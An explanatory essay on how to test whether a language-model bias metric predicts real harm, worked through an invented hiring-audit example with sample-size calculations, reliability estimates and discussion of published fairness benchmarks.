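Psychologists still disagree about what the IAT predicts, partly because they never agreed in advance on which behaviour it should predict. Predictions are easier to test in language models, but few people who build bias tests do so. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks included a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty, fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

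An invented example, with invented figures, can show what the missing evidence would look like. A recruitment platform uses a language model to decide which applicants for management jobs get an interview, and Maya, an auditor, suspects that the model passes over women. Her test gives a model some men's and women's first names and a list of words such as "decisive" and "helpful", and asks it to match each word with a name. The *leader score* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the model favours men's names for the leadership words.

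### Name the harm first

The harm Maya wants to predict is that women lose interviews that men with the same application would get. Her criterion is the gap in interview rates between identical applications under men's and women's names, at the platform's real cut-off. Writing this down early stops her from switching to another criterion later if the metric fails. If the leader score doesn't predict the interview gap but correlates with the tone of rejection letters, that correlation is a new hypothesis, and she needs new data to test it.

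A badly chosen criterion can hide the harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted patients' future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally sick White patients. As a result, only 18 per cent of the patients the software picked were Black. Anyone who had validated the software against costs would have thought it worked well. Maya would make the same mistake if she took past recruiters' choices as the correct answers, because a model that had copied their preference for men would look accurate.

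The criterion also has to name a group and a setting. *HALF* (2025) tested models on 12 datasets that resemble real uses and gave more weight to the uses where bias does more harm. Models with low bias in one domain often had severe bias in another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 24 of the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Those that ranked higher on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes. With 24 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a weaker link for gender. Validating a metric on race therefore wouldn't show that it works for Maya's purpose.

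### Decide how small a gap still matters

Maya should set the margin, the smallest gap she cares about, before she sees any results. The easiest way is to count the people affected. Suppose 500,000 women apply through the platform each year. If 10 per cent would get an interview under a man's name but only 9 per cent do under their own, 5,000 women lose an interview because of the one-point gap. If the platform thinks it could defend at most 500 lost interviews, the margin is 500 ÷ 500,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

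A conventional margin can be far too wide at this scale, even one like Abdullah X's 0.10 standard deviations, which was reasonable for a study of eight models. If the platform interviews the top 10 per cent and the model lowers women's scores by that much, their interview rate falls to about 8.4 per cent, and about 8,200 women lose an interview.

Maya can detect a one-point gap fairly cheaply by sending the model each résumé twice, once as Julia and once as Ben. Only the résumés whose result changes with the name tell her anything about the gap. If 2 per cent get an interview only as Ben and 1 per cent only as Julia, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap takes

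(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,350 résumés

Detecting a difference between interview rates of 10 and 9 per cent would take about 13,500 men and 13,500 women if their résumés were not paired. The 0.1-point margin is much harder to check, even with pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. It takes a hundred times as many pairs as a 1-point difference, or about 235,000, if the name changes the result for the same share of pairs in both tests.

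Small effects on opinion don't add up the way they do in hiring. Suppose a slanted answer moves its reader by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and one user in 200 reads such an answer. Average opinion then moves by 0.01 points. In the hiring case, a tiny average effect still means that 5,000 women each lost something definite. A few thousand people who feel slightly differently about a tax may never act differently as a result, though they could swing a very close vote. A margin for a persuasion metric should therefore be stated in votes or decisions, because nobody knows how much harm a 0.01-point shift in opinion does.

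### Repeat it, reword it and change the user

Running the same prompt again and again removes only part of the noise. A model's score on one run reflects its general tendency, its reaction to that particular wording, and chance. Suppose that across models these have variances of 4, 6 and 10. Only the first is what Maya wants to measure:

| How Maya tests each model | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
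| one wording, once | 4 ÷ (4 + 6 + 10) | 0.20 |
| one wording, 100 times | 4 ÷ (4 + 6 + 0.1) | 0.40 |
| 20 wordings, 5 times each | 4 ÷ (4 + 0.3 + 0.1) | 0.91 |

The last two rows use the same number of prompts. Bean and colleagues note that exams written for people rarely include several phrasings of the same question, though language models are known to react to small changes in wording. Anyone who borrows a test from psychology will therefore probably have to write the rewordings themselves.

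Averaging over wordings makes sense because a model's reaction to any single wording matters little, but averaging over users can hide bias. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested mostly switched sides when the asker was a conservative Republican. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the share of questions on which they sided with Democrats changed by no more than 5 points. These are real differences in how the models treat people, and an average would not describe the treatment of any of these users.

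Maya should run her test with descriptions of recruiters who use the platform, such as one at a bank, one at a nursery and one at a firm that advertises its diversity targets. If the leader score is 0.5 for the bank and 0 for the others, she should report all three scores. If the platform insists on a single number, she can average the scores, weighting each by how many applications that kind of recruiter handles.

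### Measure the decisions with separate materials

To measure the criterion, Maya needs the platform's own prompt, real job advertisements, complete applications and the real cut-off. A simplified version could miss the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details about a company revealed gaps that a plainer prompt hadn't. She should also keep every name and word used in the leader score out of this test, and run the two tests in separate conversations. Hodel and colleagues used the same words in both tests, so their correlation of 0.73 doesn't show how well their metric would predict a model's behaviour with other words.

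Two tests can agree because they share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. A benchmark's ranking for gender bias was closer to its own ranking for racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking for gender bias, although two benchmarks that measure gender bias should rank the models alike. In benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

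Rankings from different bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. Bias may be several different things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, so this disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is bad. But if someone chooses a model for its low bias score, that score may be due to the format of the test.

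A bias test can also measure ability. BBQ, a popular benchmark, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model.

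Maya can guard against both problems with two controls. One is a version of her word test that doesn't involve people, such as pairing garden tools and kitchen tools with neutral words. The other is a general measure of each model's ability. If either predicts the interview gap as well as the leader score does, she has no evidence that gender associations explain the prediction.

She should also choose her words and prompts using one set of models and jobs, then test the finished metric on others. If she tries 50 word lists and keeps the one that best matches the interview gap, its correlation will look too high even if none of the lists can predict the gap. Abdullah X avoided this by fixing the prompts, the list of models and the analysis plan before running the main study.

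### Choose what to compare

Maya can calculate a correlation across models, across jobs within one model, or before and after someone changes a model. A platform choosing between suppliers needs the correlation across models, to learn whether the model with the lower leader score will treat women better. A platform that has already chosen a supplier needs the correlation across jobs, to learn which vacancies to check. A developer that wants to train the bias away needs the before-and-after comparison, to learn what happens to the gap when the score falls.

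A good result for one of these purposes can go with a terrible result for another. Here are the leader score and the interview gap, in percentage points, for three jobs and two models:

| Job | Model A: score | Model A: gap | Model B: score | Model B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office manager | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| sales director | 0.2 | 6 | 0.7 | 2 |
| plant manager | 0.3 | 7 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each model, the score predicts the gap perfectly, so Maya could use it to find the jobs that need checking. But the model with the lower scores has much larger gaps, so a platform that used the score to choose a supplier would pick the wrong one. If Maya pooled all six pairs of numbers, she would get a correlation of −0.76, which she couldn't use to judge the score for either purpose.

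Comparisons across models are the hardest to do well, because they need so many models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed is

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

| True correlation | Variance explained | Independent models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | about 194 |
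| 0.3 | 9% | about 85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 29 |
| 0.7 | 49% | about 14 |

Most studies of bias in language models have used far fewer than 85 models. Even 85 is only enough to show that the correlation isn't zero. If the observed correlation is 0.3, the true value could still be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.48.

The models also need to be independent. Two sizes of the same model, or two releases a few months apart, often share faults. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families, so they calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. If all 53 models were independent, the study could reliably detect a correlation of at least 0.38. If models from the same family behaved identically, the study would effectively have only 31 models, and the correlation would have to be at least 0.48 to be reliably detected.

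Within one model, Maya can easily have thousands of items, enough for even a very weak relationship to be statistically significant. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) tested whether 13 models that handle Dutch were more biased on the stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people that human raters considered more harmful. For one model, the p-value had 134 zeros after the decimal point, so the relationship was almost certainly not due to chance, but the correlation was only 0.12, which explains less than 1.5 per cent of the variance. With that many items, statistical significance is almost no evidence that a score is useful, so Maya should judge hers by how many of the worst jobs it finds.

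### Compare it with simply testing the decisions

Suppose Maya's leader score turns out to have a correlation of 0.4 with the interview gap over the following year, which the platform measures by resubmitting real applications under changed names. That is slightly better than the IAT managed even in its best-matched studies. But before the year began, Maya also ran a direct test, in which she sent each model 2,350 résumés as both Julia and Ben. The direct test has a correlation of 0.8 with the later gap and 0.5 with the leader score. The share of the variance that the two explain together is

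(0.8² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.48 ÷ 0.75 = 0.64

The direct test alone explains 0.8², or 0.64, of the variance. The leader score is predictive, but it adds nothing to what Maya already knew. Jacobs and Wallach quote a remark that a new measure is probably unnecessary if it captures exactly what the old one did.

The leader score could still be useful for decisions that nobody has tested. Maya could check this by running the direct test on ten kinds of job and seeing whether adding the leader score improves her predictions for 30 others. This is a fairer trial of the metric, since its defenders say a covert test is meant to cover unforeseen decisions. The leader score might help here, because *HALF* suggests that direct test results in one domain may be weak predictors of results in another. But the same findings make it less likely that one list of words about leadership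 will work for nurses, welders and accountants.

If the leader score costs a few cents and the direct test costs a few dollars, the saving is too small to justify a worse prediction. The leader score would be easier to justify if the direct test needed months of real transcripts that a company wouldn't release.

### Lower the score and watch the gap

A platform that only wants a warning can use a score that predicts the gap without causing it. But a developer that wants to train models to lower their leader score needs to know that the gap will fall too, because attempts to lower bias scores, in people and in models, have often left behaviour almost unchanged.

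A developer could test whether the word-test score and the interview gap between men and women have a common cause by comparing three copies of each model. The developer trains one copy to assign leadership words equally to men and women, trains another for just as long on unrelated text, and leaves the third alone. If the interview gap shrinks only in the first copy, the training has changed something that affects both the score and the interview decisions. If the score drops from 0.5 to 0 but the gap stays at one point, the training has only taught the model to pass the word test. Instructing the model to treat everyone fairly would be a poor substitute for the training, because the instruction could lower the score and the gap even if they were unconnected.

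This comparison needs fewer models than a correlation does because each model serves as its own control. Törnberg and Schimmel used the same logic with only six models, all of which shifted further for a conservative asker than for a progressive one. If each model were equally likely to shift further for either asker, the chance of all six agreeing would be 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about 0.03. With five models, even a unanimous result would have a probability of about 0.06. Agreement in direction doesn't show how large the effect is, so Maya would still have to measure the change in each model's gap precisely.

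Bean and colleagues warn that developers gradually fit their methods to a popular benchmark, even when acting in good faith. Once suppliers know that the platform checks the leader score, they have a reason to train on lists like Maya's, and a low score may then mean only that a supplier has done so. Maya should therefore keep some of her names and words private and repeat the comparison with the interview gap for each new generation of models.

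### Count how often it happens

Exposure is hard for outsiders to measure, because only the company can see what its users ask. OpenAI has measured it for users' names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took real ChatGPT requests and compared the model's answers when the user had one name or another. GPT-4o then judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and reported general patterns to the researchers without showing them the chats. The study covered six models and 66 kinds of task.

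According to *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, answer quality didn't differ between groups. The rate of harmful stereotypes was about 0.1 per cent overall, and up to about 1 per cent in some domains with older models. Longer, open-ended tasks had higher rates, and "Write a story" had the highest of any prompt tested.

Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT has the user's name in only about 15 per cent of chats. If those chats are like the others, the rate of stereotyped answers based on names across all chats is 0.15 × 0.1 per cent, or about 150 per million. Any one person would rarely see such an answer, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would produce many of them, and OpenAI says that rare patterns could be harmful in the aggregate. People also reveal who they are through their dialect, their job or their children's school, so 150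 per million is probably too low a figure for stereotyped answers of every kind.

The rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 per cent of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones. It also found fewer racial stereotypes, perhaps partly because it missed some.

This is much better evidence of exposure than any test with invented prompts. It doesn't show how the answers affect readers, and Eloundou and colleagues say they can't determine the real-world effects. They treat the stereotyped answer itself as the harm. They also found fewer stereotypes after *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for better answers. This shows that training can improve the answers, but not that users were better off.

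For Maya, measuring exposure means counting the applications that the biased decisions affect. If 40 per cent of the 500,000 women apply for jobs where the platform uses the model, and the gap in those jobs is one percentage point, women lose 2,000 interviews instead of 5,000. The platform should also look at where the gap is largest and how many women apply for those jobs. A gap of 5 points in jobs with 1,000 female applicants means 50 women lose an interview, while a gap of half a point in jobs with 100,000 means 500 do.

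### Randomise when people make the decision

Suppose the platform changes its software so that the model only ranks applicants and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Maya's interview gap then describes only the model's ranking, and the recruiters may correct, preserve or widen that gap. To find out which, the platform can randomly choose, for each vacancy, whether the model is given the applicants' names when it ranks them, while recruiters get the same information in both groups. If more women get interviews when the model isn't given names, then including the names reduced the number of women interviewed despite the human review.

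It should randomise whole vacancies, since applicants for the same job compete with one another. That makes the trial larger. Detecting a rise from 9 to 10 per cent takes about 13,500 women in each group if their results are unrelated. Suppose each vacancy has 20 female applicants whose results have a correlation of 0.05, because some recruiters invite more people than others. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

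1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

So the trial needs about 26,000 women, or 1,300 vacancies, in each group. That would be a huge study for a university, but a platform with half a million female applicants a year could run it in a few weeks. No applicant would be treated worse than she is under the present system, because the trial compares that system with one that might be fairer.

After a null result, the model may still favour men, because details such as a women's football team or a career break can suggest gender when the name is hidden. The trial measures only the harm done by names. To measure the rest, Maya would need a second version with such details removed or changed.

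### Is a biased association wrong in itself?

Some people will object that a chatbot that describes women as helpers and men as leaders is already insulting women, and that nobody should have to wait for evidence from 85 models and a trial before complaining. Similarly, we usually call a racist joke racist without first asking whether it predicts discrimination.

For representational harm, that is largely right, because the harm is in the output itself. Whether a portrayal is demeaning is partly a question of values, which a correlation can't settle. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar argument about fairness, using the dispute over COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its makers called it fair because a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending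 for both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards. More data wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness is.

The objection is weaker for an association that nobody sees. If a model's internal numbers link men with leadership but its answers never do, no reader has seen a biased portrayal. People sometimes condemn someone's prejudice even when it never affects how that person acts, because they think the person holds a belief. It is far from clear that a difference in word probabilities amounts to a belief.

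Some associations accurately reflect injustice. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues examined has a model predict from someone's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and penalises different answers for different groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may therefore score worse, and calling that score "wrong in itself" would mean treating accurate information, such as the fact that women earn less than men, as a fault. In a milder example from OpenAI's study, stories written for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, which some users might welcome and others might not.

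So whether Maya needs predictive evidence depends on what she wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model gives leadership words to men more than to women | a reliable score |
| The model's answers demean women | the answers, and an argument about why they are demeaning |
| Many users are reading demeaning answers | the same, and a measure of exposure |
| The model will turn down more women than men | a direct test of its decisions, or a score that predicts them |
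| Lowering the score will help women get interviews | an experiment that lowers it |
| Recruiters who use the model will invite fewer women | a randomised trial |

The first three claims don't depend on predictive evidence, and a developer who finds a demeaning pattern can fix it without any. But all three claims depend on the score measuring what it appears to measure. If the model gives "decisive" to Ben only because his name comes first in the prompt, there is no association with men to object to.

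People often start from one of the first three claims and conclude one of the others. For example, a journalist might report that a model associates men with leadership, then warn women that they will miss out on jobs because of it. The association may be worth reporting in itself, but the warning is a prediction about interviews, and Maya would have to test it like any other prediction.
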